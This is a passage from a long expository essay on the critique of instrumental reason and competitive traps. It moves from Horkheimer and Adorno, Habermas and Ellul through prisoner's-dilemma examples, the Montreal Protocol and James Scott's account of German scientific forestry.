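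The account begins with early people's fear of a nature they could neither predict nor resist. Their cry of terror at an unfamiliar thing became its name, and once a spirit had a name, they could address and appease it. Myth was therefore already a form of explanation, since people learned from it where storms came from and what might turn them aside. Science continues the same effort more thoroughly, because people believe they are free of fear only when nothing unknown remains.

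To control a thing, a person has to classify it by what it has in common with other things, and can ignore the rest. Horkheimer and Adorno illustrate this by comparing a sacrifice with an experiment. A hind that dies on a Greek altar in place of a king's daughter stands for that one girl, while a rabbit in a laboratory is a specimen that any other rabbit could replace. Numbers take classification furthest because they make unlike things comparable, as prices do in a firm's accounts. People then come to suspect whatever they can't count or use.

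Next, people apply the same control to one another and to themselves. Horkheimer and Adorno illustrate this with Homer's story of the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus plugs his crew's ears with wax, orders them to row, and has himself tied to the mast so that he can listen. The rowers survive by hearing nothing, like factory workers who must not look up from the machine. Odysseus hears the song but cannot act on it. Both master and servants have had to suppress part of themselves, and Horkheimer and Adorno think every later system of domination has required something similar.

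Finally, people can no longer use reason to criticise how reason is used, and it becomes a "universal tool for the fabrication of all other tools". Someone who accepts only facts and calculations as knowledge can describe how a factory runs and work out how to run it faster, but no longer thinks anyone could say whether it should run that way at all. The existing order then looks as unalterable as the seasons did to people who lived by myth, and in this sense enlightenment turns back into mythology.

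Horkheimer and Adorno argue that purely formal reason, including Kant's, yields no fundamental argument against murder. They compare Kant with the Marquis de Sade, whose heroine Juliette commits her crimes with planning, self-control and no strong feeling. Kant's rule against using people merely as means plainly forbids murder, so the disagreement is about whether that rule comes from reason or from a conviction Kant already had.

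The argument depends mostly on the step from controlling nature to controlling people, which a story from Homer can illustrate but can't prove. A researcher who treats rabbits as specimens would treat her patients that way only if she also had power over them and something to gain. Horkheimer and Adorno partly grant this, since they write that abstract thinking grew out of real power, when landowners first directed the work of others from a distance. If so, an arrangement of property and command came before the habit of mind they blame.

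### Two ways to read the book

Readers disagree about how much of reason the book condemns. *Adorno's Failed Aesthetics of Myth* (1999) presents the book's thesis as the claim that reason is always instrumental and a form of domination. Several passages support this reading. In the first chapter, the authors write that "Enlightenment is totalitarian", treat power and knowledge as synonyms, and compare the enlightened thinker's relation to things with a dictator's relation to people. They argue that even the logical order of concepts, in which the general stands above the particular, mirrors a social hierarchy. In the preface, they write that rationality has tended toward self-destruction from the start.

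Others take Horkheimer and Adorno to mean that reason has become one-sided and that people must use it to examine its own effects. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends this interpretation, and the preface to *Dialectic of Enlightenment* strongly supports it. Horkheimer and Adorno state there that freedom in society "is inseparable from enlightenment thinking", and that they criticise enlightenment to prepare a positive concept of it. In the first chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, they locate the error in the assumption that there is nothing to know beyond what mathematics can register, rather than in analysis as such. They also argue that rulers can't keep language and machines to themselves, because everyone has to learn to use them, and that people can use concepts to measure an injustice as well as to commit one. Near the end of the chapter they write: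 "The fault lies in a social context which induces blindness."

The second interpretation fits the authors' stated purpose, and it's hard to see why they would have written the book if they believed the first. But they never wrote the sequel that was to supply the positive concept. Willem van Reijen and Jan Bransen also compared the 1944 and 1947 versions and found that the authors had replaced many Marxist terms, such as "capitalism", with more general ones. A reader of the later version could easily conclude that the authors blamed thought rather than an economic system.

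### Oakeshott on technical knowledge

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott also traced the trouble back to Francis Bacon, in his 1947 essay "Rationalism in Politics". He was a conservative and had little else in common with the Frankfurt School. He thought that every skilled activity involves both technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules and learn from a book, and practical knowledge, which exists only in use and which people acquire by working alongside someone who has it. Memorising a cookery book, for example, teaches someone the technique of cooking but doesn't make them a good cook.

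Oakeshott's rationalist believes that only technical knowledge counts as knowledge. In politics he therefore distrusts custom, treats government as a kind of engineering and wants a doctrine that he can apply anywhere. Oakeshott found this attitude in all parties. He described Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, an attack on economic planning, as a plan to resist all planning, and said that such a plan may be better than its opposite but belongs to the same style of politics.

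Oakeshott criticizes a mistaken theory of knowledge, so he doesn't have to condemn reasoning. The planner in his essay reasons from too little, because he has thrown away much of what experienced people know. This view runs into difficulty when a custom is unjust. Slaveholders also had practical knowledge, including how to keep slaves from escaping. In a 1951 lecture, Oakeshott answered that a tradition contains hints of how to reform it. He argued that women deserved the vote because English law and custom already treated them as full members of society in most other respects. But a tradition usually contains several incompatible hints, and people then have to argue about which to follow. Oakeshott says little about how they could do that well.

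### Habermas: reason as giving and testing reasons

Jürgen Habermas, who was Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt in the 1950s, tried to give that account. Nicholls (2026) notes in *Jürgen Habermas (1929-2026)* that the German-language obituaries could make him seem *the* philosopher of the twentieth century. Habermas shared his teachers' worry about a reason that only calculates, but thought they had mistaken a part of reason for the whole.

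Habermas (1987), in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity*, objects first that Horkheimer and Adorno's critique refutes itself. They present their account as true and use reason to support it. But if every exercise of reason serves power and none aims at truth, the same applies to their own book. Philosophers call this a performative contradiction, as when someone says aloud that he is mute. Calling the book only a story about how reason went wrong doesn't answer the objection. Henry Pickford, in the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory's *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (2025), compares this defence to a liar's account of how he came to lie, which we have no more reason to believe than anything else he says.

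Habermas also thinks that Horkheimer and Adorno left out much of what modern people have achieved. Scientists ask questions that go well beyond useful techniques, and constitutional states have built universal principles of law and morality into their institutions, however imperfectly. Earlier Frankfurt critics had relied on such principles and could criticize a society that proclaimed equality for failing to practice it. By the early 1940s, after fascism, Stalinism and the failure of revolution in the West, Horkheimer and Adorno no longer trusted those ideals, so they had no agreed standard left to appeal to.

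Habermas found the missing standard in ordinary conversation. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he imagines a professor who asks a student in a seminar to fetch him a glass of water. The student can object in three ways. He can say that the nearest tap is too far away, which disputes a fact. He can say that the professor has no right to treat him as a servant, which disputes a norm. Or he can say that the professor only wants to embarrass him, which disputes the professor's sincerity. Each objection calls for a reason, and the professor can then defend the request, change it or drop it.

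Habermas calls action communicative when people coordinate by agreement that is open to such objections, and strategic when one party only tries to get a result from another. If the professor threatened to fail the student, he might get his water, but he would not have shown that the request was justified. Communicative reason therefore covers ends as well as means. Habermas also changes Kant's test. Kant's man with the false promise applies it alone, whereas Habermas counts a norm as valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion free of coercion. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Habermas and the Light of Reason* contrasts him with his teachers by saying that, in his account, people address one another as equals, without first looking at each other as objects to dominate.

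### Lifeworld and system

If people can reason together about ends, Habermas has to explain why they so often don't. He distinguishes two ways a modern society holds together. The lifeworld is the background of shared meanings and habits that people draw on when they bring up children, teach, argue about politics or settle a quarrel with a neighbour, all of which depend on being able to reach an understanding. The system consists of the market economy and the state administration, where money and administrative power coordinate what people do without requiring them to agree on reasons. A shopper, for example, can buy bread without discussing its purpose with the baker.

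Habermas regards the separate economy and administration as a real gain in efficiency, since a large society could not discuss every purchase. He thinks the harm comes when money and power take over matters that depend on agreement, which he calls the colonisation of the lifeworld. Welfare law is one of his examples. To give a sick or elderly person a right to help, the state must define general conditions that she either meets or doesn't, and the help it gives is mostly money. The right protects her from having to beg. But the welfare office must also fit her life into its categories, and money can't replace everything she has lost, such as her neighbours' company.

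This shifts the blame from reason to institutional form. According to Habermas, Weber saw one lopsided pattern of modernisation, in which calculation spread faster than public argument, and mistook it for rationalisation itself. Habermas agrees with Horkheimer and Adorno that people increasingly treat questions of truth and justice as questions of usefulness. But he attributes this trend to the capitalist economy and the modern state, and thinks other modern institutions, such as democratic government, work against it. The benefits clerk may be able to discuss whether the thirty-day target is fair, but her office has no procedure for changing the target as a result, and a claimant has even less chance of starting that discussion.

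### Objections to Habermas

Nancy Fraser, an American critical theorist, pointed out in 1985 that power also operates within the lifeworld. Habermas had treated the family mainly as a place where people reach understanding, but in many households husbands controlled the money, wives did unpaid work and some men used violence. A couple's agreement about who stays at home may reflect how free each was to refuse. First Things' *Jürgen Habermas's Search for Moral Justification*, a hostile essay from the right, complains that his ideal discussion includes only progressive academics and activists. Verso's *Habermas's Sins of Omission* objects that his theory, unlike Adorno's, centres on human beings, so the treatment of the laboratory rabbit need not be justified to anyone.

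In an experiment by Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012), groups of five people discussed how to distribute income. In groups with few women, the women spoke much less than the men when the group decided by majority vote, but the gap disappeared when the decision had to be unanimous. Formal equality was evidently not enough to make the discussion equal, which supports Fraser. But changing the decision rule made discussion among similar people more equal, as Habermas would expect. He can add that anyone who complains of being silenced already relies on the standard of equal discussion.

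Defenders of Adorno object instead that he never abandoned reason. Freyenhagen (2024), in *Why Professor Habermas Would Fail a Class on "Dialectic of Enlightenment"*, reads the book as a kind of self-therapy for people who complacently regard modernity as the peak of moral progress. *On the Logic of the Performative Contradiction* (2009) makes the related argument that a critique of reason can be total without being hopeless. Pickford's replies in the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory are more detailed. He thinks Habermas pictures reason as a calculator that accepts or rejects one proposition at a time, which is close to the picture Horkheimer and Adorno attack. They always discuss reason as institutions embody it, and they knew they were contradicting themselves. In a short dialogue in the book, one speaker admits the charge and replies that his contradiction corresponds to one in society.

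That last reply is the least convincing, because a contradiction in society doesn't excuse one in a description of it. A doctor can describe a confused patient clearly. Pickford's stronger point is that the self-refutation objection works only if the pursuit of truth and the pursuit of power exclude each other. A lawyer may want to win and still present sound evidence. If reasoning can both serve domination and reveal it, as much of the book suggests, Horkheimer and Adorno can use it without refuting themselves. Adorno's later work supports this reading. In a 1966 radio talk on education after Auschwitz, he said the only real force against a repetition was autonomy, by which he meant the ability to reflect, decide for oneself and not go along. Habermas's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that all reason is domination, which Adorno probably didn't hold.

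### How the positions answer the three questions

| Position | Does the harm occur though each person reasons well about his part? | Would a better reasoner in the same post prevent it? | Would other rules, with the same people, prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reason is domination | Yes | No, she would control people more thoroughly | No, because the same kind of thinking would produce the new rules |
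| Reason has become one-sided | Yes, if reasoning well means only calculating well | Rarely, though someone who reflects may refuse to take part | Only if society also changed enough for people to question its goals |
| Oakeshott | No, because the planners ignore what practised people know | Often, if she has experience and is free to use it | Only if the rules grow out of existing practice |
| Habermas | Yes | No, as long as nobody can challenge the goal | Yes, if the rules let those affected discuss and revise it |

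The view that all reason is domination is the only one that blames reason itself in all three answers, and it has the least evidence behind it. Its holders would have to show that every reform fails from the same cause, and even the small experiment on discussion groups counts against that. The view that reason has become one-sided is closer to Habermas's than it appears from their dispute, since both sides want people to be able to question the goals they serve. Adorno put more hope in individuals who refuse to go along, while Habermas put more in procedures that require institutions to consider objections.

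Habermas's remedy in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) relies on law to carry the results of public discussion into the administration. This might work for a ministry, because parliament can change its target, but it's less clear how it would work for a firm. A mill owner who let his weavers help decide what the mill was for would still have to match the prices of competitors who didn't.

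## Ellul and the market: competition that no participant can stop

A mill owner who has to match his rivals' prices may agree with his weavers about what the mill is for and still be unable to act on it. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, thought that nearly everyone in a modern society was in this position. He blamed competition among methods rather than a habit of mind or any particular office. On his account, the most efficient method drives out the rest, and people then adapt their lives to it.

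Ellul, who taught the history of institutions at the University of Bordeaux, set out his view in *La Technique* (1954). The book became best known in the United States, as *The Technological Society* (1964). He defined technique as all the methods, in every human activity, that people have worked out rationally and that have "absolute efficiency" for their stage of development. A machine is the purest example, but a filing system, an advertising campaign and a training schedule for sprinters also count, because people designed each of them to get more of some result for less effort.

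Robert Merton, who had described how officials turn rules into ends, wrote the foreword to the translation. *Technique and Control*, a recent book on Ellul's sociology, quotes Merton's summary of modern civilisation as a quest for "continually improved means to carelessly examined ends".

### The traits of technique

Ellul attributed seven traits to technique, according to *Confronting the Technological Society*, a New Atlantis essay on Ellul's book and its critics. He passed quickly over rationality and artificiality because other writers had covered them, and discussed the other five at length.

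Automatism matters most to Ellul's argument. He thought "the one best way", a phrase popularised by American efficiency experts, described how modern people settle practical questions. Once engineers have measured two methods and found one better, he argued, nobody really chooses between them, any more than people choose whether four is greater than three. In his view, a hospital director who orders the faster scanner is only confirming the result of a measurement.

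Ellul used the term "self-augmentation" to mean that techniques multiply at a growing rate without anyone planning it. Thousands of people make small improvements. Each improvement makes others possible, and many also create problems that require new techniques. Cars, for example, led to traffic lights, driving tests, parking rules and compulsory insurance.

Techniques also depend on one another and form a whole. A factory that produces in bulk needs advertising, credit, railways and a workforce living nearby, and planners then lay out housing and roads to suit it. Ellul concluded that people can't keep the good techniques and discard the bad. He gave the example of the police, who have to watch everyone to be sure of catching criminals, and whose files then serve a good government or a bad one. He also called techniques universal, meaning that they spread to every country and activity, under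 communism as much as under capitalism.

The last trait is autonomy. Ellul called technique "a reality in itself" with its own laws, and wrote that it "tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitation". The New Atlantis applies this to standardised tests in American schools. Legislators, test publishers, data analysts and teachers all come to work on raising scores, and lose sight of the purposes of education. Goodhart's law already describes this, but Ellul goes further. He would expect a legislature that abolished the test to adopt another, because it would still need some way to compare schools.

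### What "autonomy" could mean

Taken literally, autonomy is the causal claim that once a more efficient method exists, people will adopt it whatever their values, laws or politics. Ellul held, for example, that automation became technically possible first, and that factory owners and generals found the economic and military reasons that seem to explain their choice afterwards. On a weaker reading, "autonomy" is a figure of speech for the combined result of many uncoordinated human choices.

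Ellul's text supports both readings. He wrote that individuals' acts and ideas have no influence "here and now" on social, political or economic mechanisms, which sounds like the causal claim. But he also called his forecast an extrapolation that events might prove false, and said it assumed people would not pull themselves together. His translator, John Wilkinson, thought Ellul exaggerated on purpose. The New Atlantis suggests that the book's worst weakness may be that it is hard to tell whether Ellul is describing society or extending a tendency to its limit.

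Ellul's history of technique also counts against the causal claim. He explained its rapid growth in nineteenth-century Europe by five conditions, including a growing population, a stable but adaptable economy, and a society willing to give up old taboos and group loyalties. If technique needed all five, then it doesn't develop only by its own laws, and a society without them might have developed differently.

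Critics have often accused Ellul of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and decides how people live. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg objects that human decisions drive technical progress. Nolen Gertz (2023) replies in Commonweal that Ellul was pessimistic because he knew this, and that he wanted readers to ask what it would take for them to decide differently. Ellul saw three ways out: a nuclear war, an act of God, or people waking up to what they had made. Gertz answers the charge of determinism, but only by treating technology's autonomy as a figure of speech.

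An early reviewer also complained that the thesis is largely true by definition. If whatever method people adopt counts as the efficient one, no choice they make could contradict Ellul. *Technique and Control* argues that critics should judge the theory by its accuracy rather than its gloom, and finds it confirmed by the growth of large, centralised institutions since the 1950s. But Weber would have predicted the same growth. The book also classes social movements as carriers of technique because they respond to problems with regulation, planning and publicity, which means that even a successful protest would confirm the theory.

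A fair test would state in advance what a method is supposed to be efficient at, then look for societies that knew of the better method, could afford it and refused it. Austria refused such a method in November 1978, when 50.5 per cent of voters decided against starting the completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The station has never run, although Austria has imported electricity from neighbours that use reactors. The European Community also banned growth hormones for cattle in the late 1980s, although they fatten the animals faster on the same feed.

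The hormone ban has lasted partly because it also covers imported beef, so farmers who obey it don't lose customers to foreign farmers who use hormones. Keeping the ban has been expensive. After the World Trade Organization ruled against it, the United States imposed punitive tariffs in 1999 on about $117 million of European goods a year. These cases refute the literal claim that technique accepts no limitation, but it may still be true that people find it hard to refuse an efficient method while their competitors remain free to use it.

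### Efficient at what?

It is also doubtful that efficiency decides which method wins. The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) describes two rival ways of automating American machine tools. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements on tape and repeated them. In the other, numerical control, programmers in an office wrote the instructions. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control largely because it took decisions away from the machinists, and that the Air Force, which paid for much of its development, cared less about cost than a small workshop would. Numerical control could also cut complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could shape by hand, which counts somewhat against his argument.

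Noble's case shows that "the one best way" is incomplete until someone specifies which results and drawbacks count. A method may save labour but waste fuel, or produce more cloth but injure more weavers. An army may judge a method by firepower, and a manager by how little it relies on skilled men. In a market, firms mostly judge methods by profit, and Ellul underestimated how much this matters. He thought technique had made Marx's account of society, which centred on capital, outdated, but he never explained why an owner who disliked a profitable method would have to adopt it.

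### Two firms and a safeguard

In a constructed example, two firms make the same paint. Both ventilate their workshops, which costs money but protects the workers' lungs. While both do this, each earns a profit of 4. If only one stops, it can cut its prices and earns 5, while the other loses customers and earns 1. If both stop, prices fall and each earns 2. The table gives firm A's profit first.

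| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A drops it** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A earns 4 by keeping it too and 5 by dropping it. If B drops it, A earns 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore earns 1 more by dropping it whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both drop it and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 4 if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

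Suppose A appoints a much cleverer manager. She can see from the table that both firms will end at 2, and perhaps she also worries about the workers. But she controls only her own firm's choice. If foresight or decency leads her to keep the safeguard and B drops it, her firm earns 1 and the owners may replace her. A promise between the two managers changes nothing if neither can enforce it.

A binding rule changes the result. If the law fines a firm 2 for dropping the safeguard, a firm that drops it alone earns 5 − 2 = 3, less than the 4 it would earn by keeping it. If the other firm has also dropped it, the firm earns 2 − 2 = 0, less than the 1 it would earn by keeping it. Any fine above 1 is enough to make keeping the safeguard more profitable in both cases. Both firms then keep it, and each earns twice what it earned without the law.

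The firms can sometimes manage without a law if they expect to compete for years. Suppose each threatens to drop the safeguard for good once the other has dropped it, and let p be the chance that the market lasts another year. Keeping the safeguard brings 4 a year. A firm that cheats gets 5 once and 2 a year afterwards. Keeping is at least as good when

4/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + 2p/(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 1/3.

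Even a modest chance of future business can sustain the arrangement between two firms that watch each other closely. Sustaining it among hundreds of firms is much harder, because one firm's cheating is difficult to detect and the others can't punish the cheat without also hurting the firms that behaved well.

Some Victorian employers described their position in much the same way. Marx reports in *Capital* (1867) that in 1863 twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, petitioned for legislation on child labour. They said they deplored the existing system's evils but that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. Parliament extended the factory laws to potteries the following year.

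Late in life, Ellul proposed an "ethics of nonpower", by which people would agree not to do everything they are capable of. He left it unclear how this would come about. If a single paint firm adopts this ethic, it earns 1 and may close. Ellul's proposal can work between competitors only if they agree to it and can hold one another to the agreement.

### Selection without calculation

The result in this example doesn't depend on each manager working out what to do. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a market can favour profitable methods even if firms choose them by accident, because the firms that happen to use them survive and grow.

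Suppose many paint firms meet in random pairs, and their managers follow habit and never calculate. If a fraction q of the firms keep the safeguard, a firm that keeps it earns 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q on average, and one that has dropped it earns 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q, which is always 1 more. If firms grow in proportion to their profits, those without the safeguard make up more and more of the industry, and average profit falls from nearly 4 towards 2. This happens without anyone reasoning badly or doing the calculating that Horkheimer and Adorno feared.

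*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, extends this pattern to much of social life. Alexander reads Moloch, a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children, as a symbol of competition in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". He imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so together they wipe out all the profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. A farmer who switches his off then earns $999 and leaves the others with $699. The other farmers have the same reason to switch theirs off, and they do so one after another until no farm makes a profit.

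Alexander generalises from such cases. When people compete for one thing, some find they can get more of it by giving up something else they value, such as leisure, honesty or clean water. Those who do so get ahead, and the rest must follow or drop out. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, but without what they gave up. Any value that doesn't help a competitor win is at risk. His examples include arms races and governments that lower taxes to attract one another's businesses, so he does not think capitalism is the whole problem.

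*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish people, and that niceness can win if we assume they are only 95 per cent selfish. To check this roughly with the paint firms, suppose each manager values her rival's profit one-twentieth as much as her own. If the rival keeps the safeguard, keeping it too is worth 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 to her, and dropping it is worth 5 + 0.05 = 5.05. She still drops it, and would unless she valued the rival's profit at least a third as much as her own. Concern for the workers could have a much larger effect. Dropping the safeguard gains her firm only 1, so if she gives their suffering a weight of one-twentieth, she will refuse whenever the harm to them exceeds 20. Slight concern for others can therefore prevent large harms that bring small profits. However, her firm still earns less than its rivals,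 and a firm with thin margins may not last.

But many firms don't have thin margins. A brand, a patent or a good location gives an owner room to give up some profit, and customers can punish a seller whose product makes them ill. Alexander acknowledges such limits on the harm competition does, including spare resources and firms often competing to supply things people want. He expects most of these limits to be temporary and puts his long-term hope in coordination. The survival of so much ordinary kindness after centuries of trade gives some reason to doubt his forecast.

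### Polanyi: who made the market

Alexander writes as if such traps arise wherever people compete. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that competition came to govern so much of life because governments made it do so.

Polanyi defined a commodity as something that people produce for sale. Cloth fits the definition, but labour and land don't, because labour is what people do with their lives and land is a part of nature that nobody made. He called labour, land and money fictitious commodities. An economy run entirely by markets must still treat them as real commodities, which Polanyi thought was dangerous. When the price of cloth falls, an owner can leave a loom idle until the price recovers, but an idle weaver still has to eat. A landowner can respond to high timber prices by felling a forest that protects the valley below from floods.

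In Polanyi's account, Parliament created the English labour market partly through the Poor Law of 1834, which aimed to stop relief for able-bodied people outside the workhouse. People without property then had to take whatever wage an employer offered. But society soon began to protect itself through factory laws, trade unions, public health measures and tariffs. Polanyi called the expansion of the market and this protective response the double movement, and observed that the protective measures came from politicians with very different views. He didn't think protection was always benign, and he saw fascism as one way out of a market system that had stopped working.

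Alan Macfarlane argued in *The Origins of English Individualism* (1978) that the English had bought and sold land and hired labour freely since at least the thirteenth century, so Polanyi probably dated the change too late and made it too sudden. Polanyi's main point doesn't depend on the date. Legislators decide what people may sell and on what terms, as they did when they abolished slavery or limited working hours, so they may be able to change the paint manufacturers' situation even though the manufacturers can't. On Polanyi's account, undirected competition is therefore closer to institutional form, as a set of rules that people wrote and could amend.

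### Hayek: prices and scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave the main reason to be careful about changing markets. He argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs exists only in fragments, held by people who know the particular circumstances of a time and place. A shipper, for example, may make his living by knowing which vessels will otherwise sail half-empty. This resembles what the anthropologist James Scott calls metis, practical knowledge that is hard to write down. A planning board can't collect this knowledge because the board relies on statistics, which necessarily lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that may matter to a particular decision.

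The person on the spot has the opposite difficulty, since he knows his own circumstances but little about the rest of the economy. Hayek thought that such a person could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, the price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin or look for substitutes. Hardly any of them need to know what happened. For Hayek, the price system lets people coordinate the use of resources even though knowledge is divided among many of them.

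In later work Hayek added that a market, unlike a firm or an army, has no single goal. The same timber merchant can supply a church, a casino and a school, and none of the three has to approve of the others' purposes. If he is right, describing a market as an institution that efficiently pursues a narrow end is misleading, and Ellul's fear of one standard imposed on every activity would apply better to a planned economy.

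This is a serious objection to Ellul, but only a partial answer to Alexander. A market may have no goal, but every firm in it has to take in more from its customers than it spends. Damage to the paint workers' lungs affects that balance only if somebody makes the firm pay for it, through higher wages, lawsuits or fines. Hayek accepted this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He wrote that limits on working hours and bans on poisonous substances are compatible with competition, and that owners don't bear all the damage from factory smoke or the clearing of forests. He asked that such rules apply to everyone alike and that their benefits exceed their costs.

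Hayek's view also explains why a prisoner's dilemma between firms may be good for everyone else. If we replace "keep the safeguard" with "keep the price high", the table of profits describes a cartel. Each firm gains by undercutting the other, both end up with 2, and customers get cheaper paint. A binding rule that kept the price high would cost the public money. So even if competitors are trapped, that doesn't by itself show that anyone should release them. We also need to know who is harmed by what the firms give up, and in the ventilation case it is the workers.

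### How competitors gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, looked for substitutes but largely stopped around 1980. The substitutes would have cost several times as much, and few customers would have bought them while CFCs remained legal.

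Governments changed this with the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The first version required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required industrial countries to stop almost entirely by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a manufacturer could gain little by moving abroad, and a common fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member state of the United Nations has now joined. According to the 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, the parties have phased out nearly 99 per cent of controlled ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

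Enforcement mattered long after the ban. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A second team traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China. By 2019 emissions had fallen back sharply.

Several things made this case easier than most. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest could expect to profit from selling the substitutes. The United States also did not face a prisoner's dilemma with other countries. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring long-run benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country took part. The American government therefore had good reason to act alone, although the chemical companies and their customers needed a rule that bound their rivals.

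This case supports only part of Ellul's theory. People limited a highly efficient technique because of the harm it did, which he thought could not happen unless they became aware of their situation. But many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to amend the treaty again, at Kigali in Rwanda, to reduce those as well. The sequence fits his account of self-augmentation, in which each technical solution creates a problem for the next one to solve, but not his claim that technique is autonomous, because governments at Kigali again restricted a method that worked.

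## Scott: simplified plans imposed by force

The Montreal Protocol worked partly because a few companies made CFCs and officials could count what they produced. James C. Scott, an American political scientist and anthropologist, used the word legibility for how easily a central authority can record, count and compare what it governs. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he asked why governments that had worked hard to gain legibility so often harmed the people they meant to help.

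Scott had first studied the people being governed. In Statecraft's *The James C. Scott Memorial Episode*, the writer Dan Wang describes how Scott moved to a small village in Malaysia, learned the language and spent much of his time talking to the poor tenant rice farmers there. They rarely confronted the authorities. Instead, they worked slowly, pretended not to understand, or agreed to a rule and then ignored it. In the later book, Scott studied the officials such people were trying to avoid.

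### Why states simplify

Scott imagines a village where families hold plots only for the main growing season, and after the harvest anyone may graze animals on them. Every seven years the village redistributes the land according to family size. When a family's tree falls, the family keeps the trunk, the neighbours take the branches, and a poorer villager may take the twigs and leaves. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Moloch essay, quotes this example in *Book Review* (Alexander 2017), his review of the book on his blog Slate Star Codex.

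A tax collector from the capital can't fit these arrangements into a register with one line per plot. It is much easier to name one owner for each plot and tax him. Once the courts accept the register as proof of ownership, the poor villager no longer has a legal claim to the twigs, so land use in the village comes to resemble what the register shows.

People also change their behaviour in response to what officials count. French officials in the eighteenth century taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. Peasants then built houses with fewer openings, and Scott thought their health suffered for more than a century. In the Philippines in 1849, the Spanish governor assigned families surnames from a catalogue and told officials to reject any document that used another name.

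Scott did not want states to stop doing this altogether. A ministry that hopes to vaccinate every child has to know how many children there are and where they live.

### Four conditions for a disaster

On Scott's account, the worst disasters of state planning required four things together:

1. Officials reduce nature and society to simple administrative categories.
2. Planners hold a high-modernist ideology, an extreme confidence that experts can redesign all of social life on scientific principles.
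3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the design on people.
4. Civil society, meaning the associations, parties and newspapers through which people might resist, is too weak to stop it.

A land register gives a planner the means to rearrange the countryside, and high modernism makes him want to do it. He can begin if he can use the police to enforce his plan. If there is also no opposition party or free press, he can continue after the plan has started to fail.

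Scott thought high modernists claimed the prestige of science without adopting its habits, and he called them "unscientifically optimistic". A high modernist who believed that spruce would outgrow beech would plant spruce everywhere, without first planting both to compare them as a scientist would. Scott therefore objected to claims of complete knowledge combined with the power to act on them. He didn't share the suspicion of calculation itself that runs through *Dialectic of Enlightenment*.

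### Counting the German forest

In the late eighteenth century, rulers in Prussia and Saxony depended on timber for revenue and worried that it would run out. Their foresters needed to know how much wood a forest held and how much they could cut each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann devised a way to count the trees of each size. His assistants walked through a plot side by side, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size, and marked every tree with the matching nail. Beckmann then subtracted the leftover nails of each colour from the starting number. Other foresters worked out tables that converted each size of tree into a volume of wood.

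The tables omitted most of what villagers took from the forest, such as grazing, firewood, berries, medicinal herbs and fallen leaves for animal bedding. Over the next century foresters made the woods more like the tables by felling mixed stands, clearing the undergrowth and planting Norway spruce of the same age in straight rows.

The first planting of spruce usually did very well, growing in soil that mixed woodland had enriched for centuries. The trees took about 80 years to reach felling size. The second planting was often worse. Scott relies here on Richard Plochmann, a German forester who wrote in 1968 that two or three generations of pure spruce could reduce production by 20 to 30 per cent. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace what they had removed.

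Some experts had recommended mixed forests from early on. Heinrich Cotta, who founded the Saxon forestry academy at Tharandt, wrote in 1828 that mixed stands grow better because different species use the soil differently, and that insects and storms damage them less. But Georg Ludwig Hartig, who ran the Prussian forest service, advised against mixing conifers with broadleaved trees. In 1886 Karl Gayer, a professor in Munich, published a book arguing for mixed forest.

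Cotta's advice had little effect partly because of how foresters calculated a forest's value. From the 1850s Max Robert Pressler, who also taught at Tharandt, argued that foresters should treat a forest as an investment and discount future timber at a rate of interest. Suppose the first harvest, in 80 years, will bring 100 thalers. At 3 per cent interest, it is worth 100/1.03⁸⁰ today, or about 9.4 thalers. If planting pure spruce will lower the second harvest, in 160 years, by 25 thalers, that loss is worth 25/1.03¹⁶⁰ today, or about 0.2 thalers. A forester could therefore use this calculation to justify planting pure spruce even if he knew exactly what would happen to the soil.

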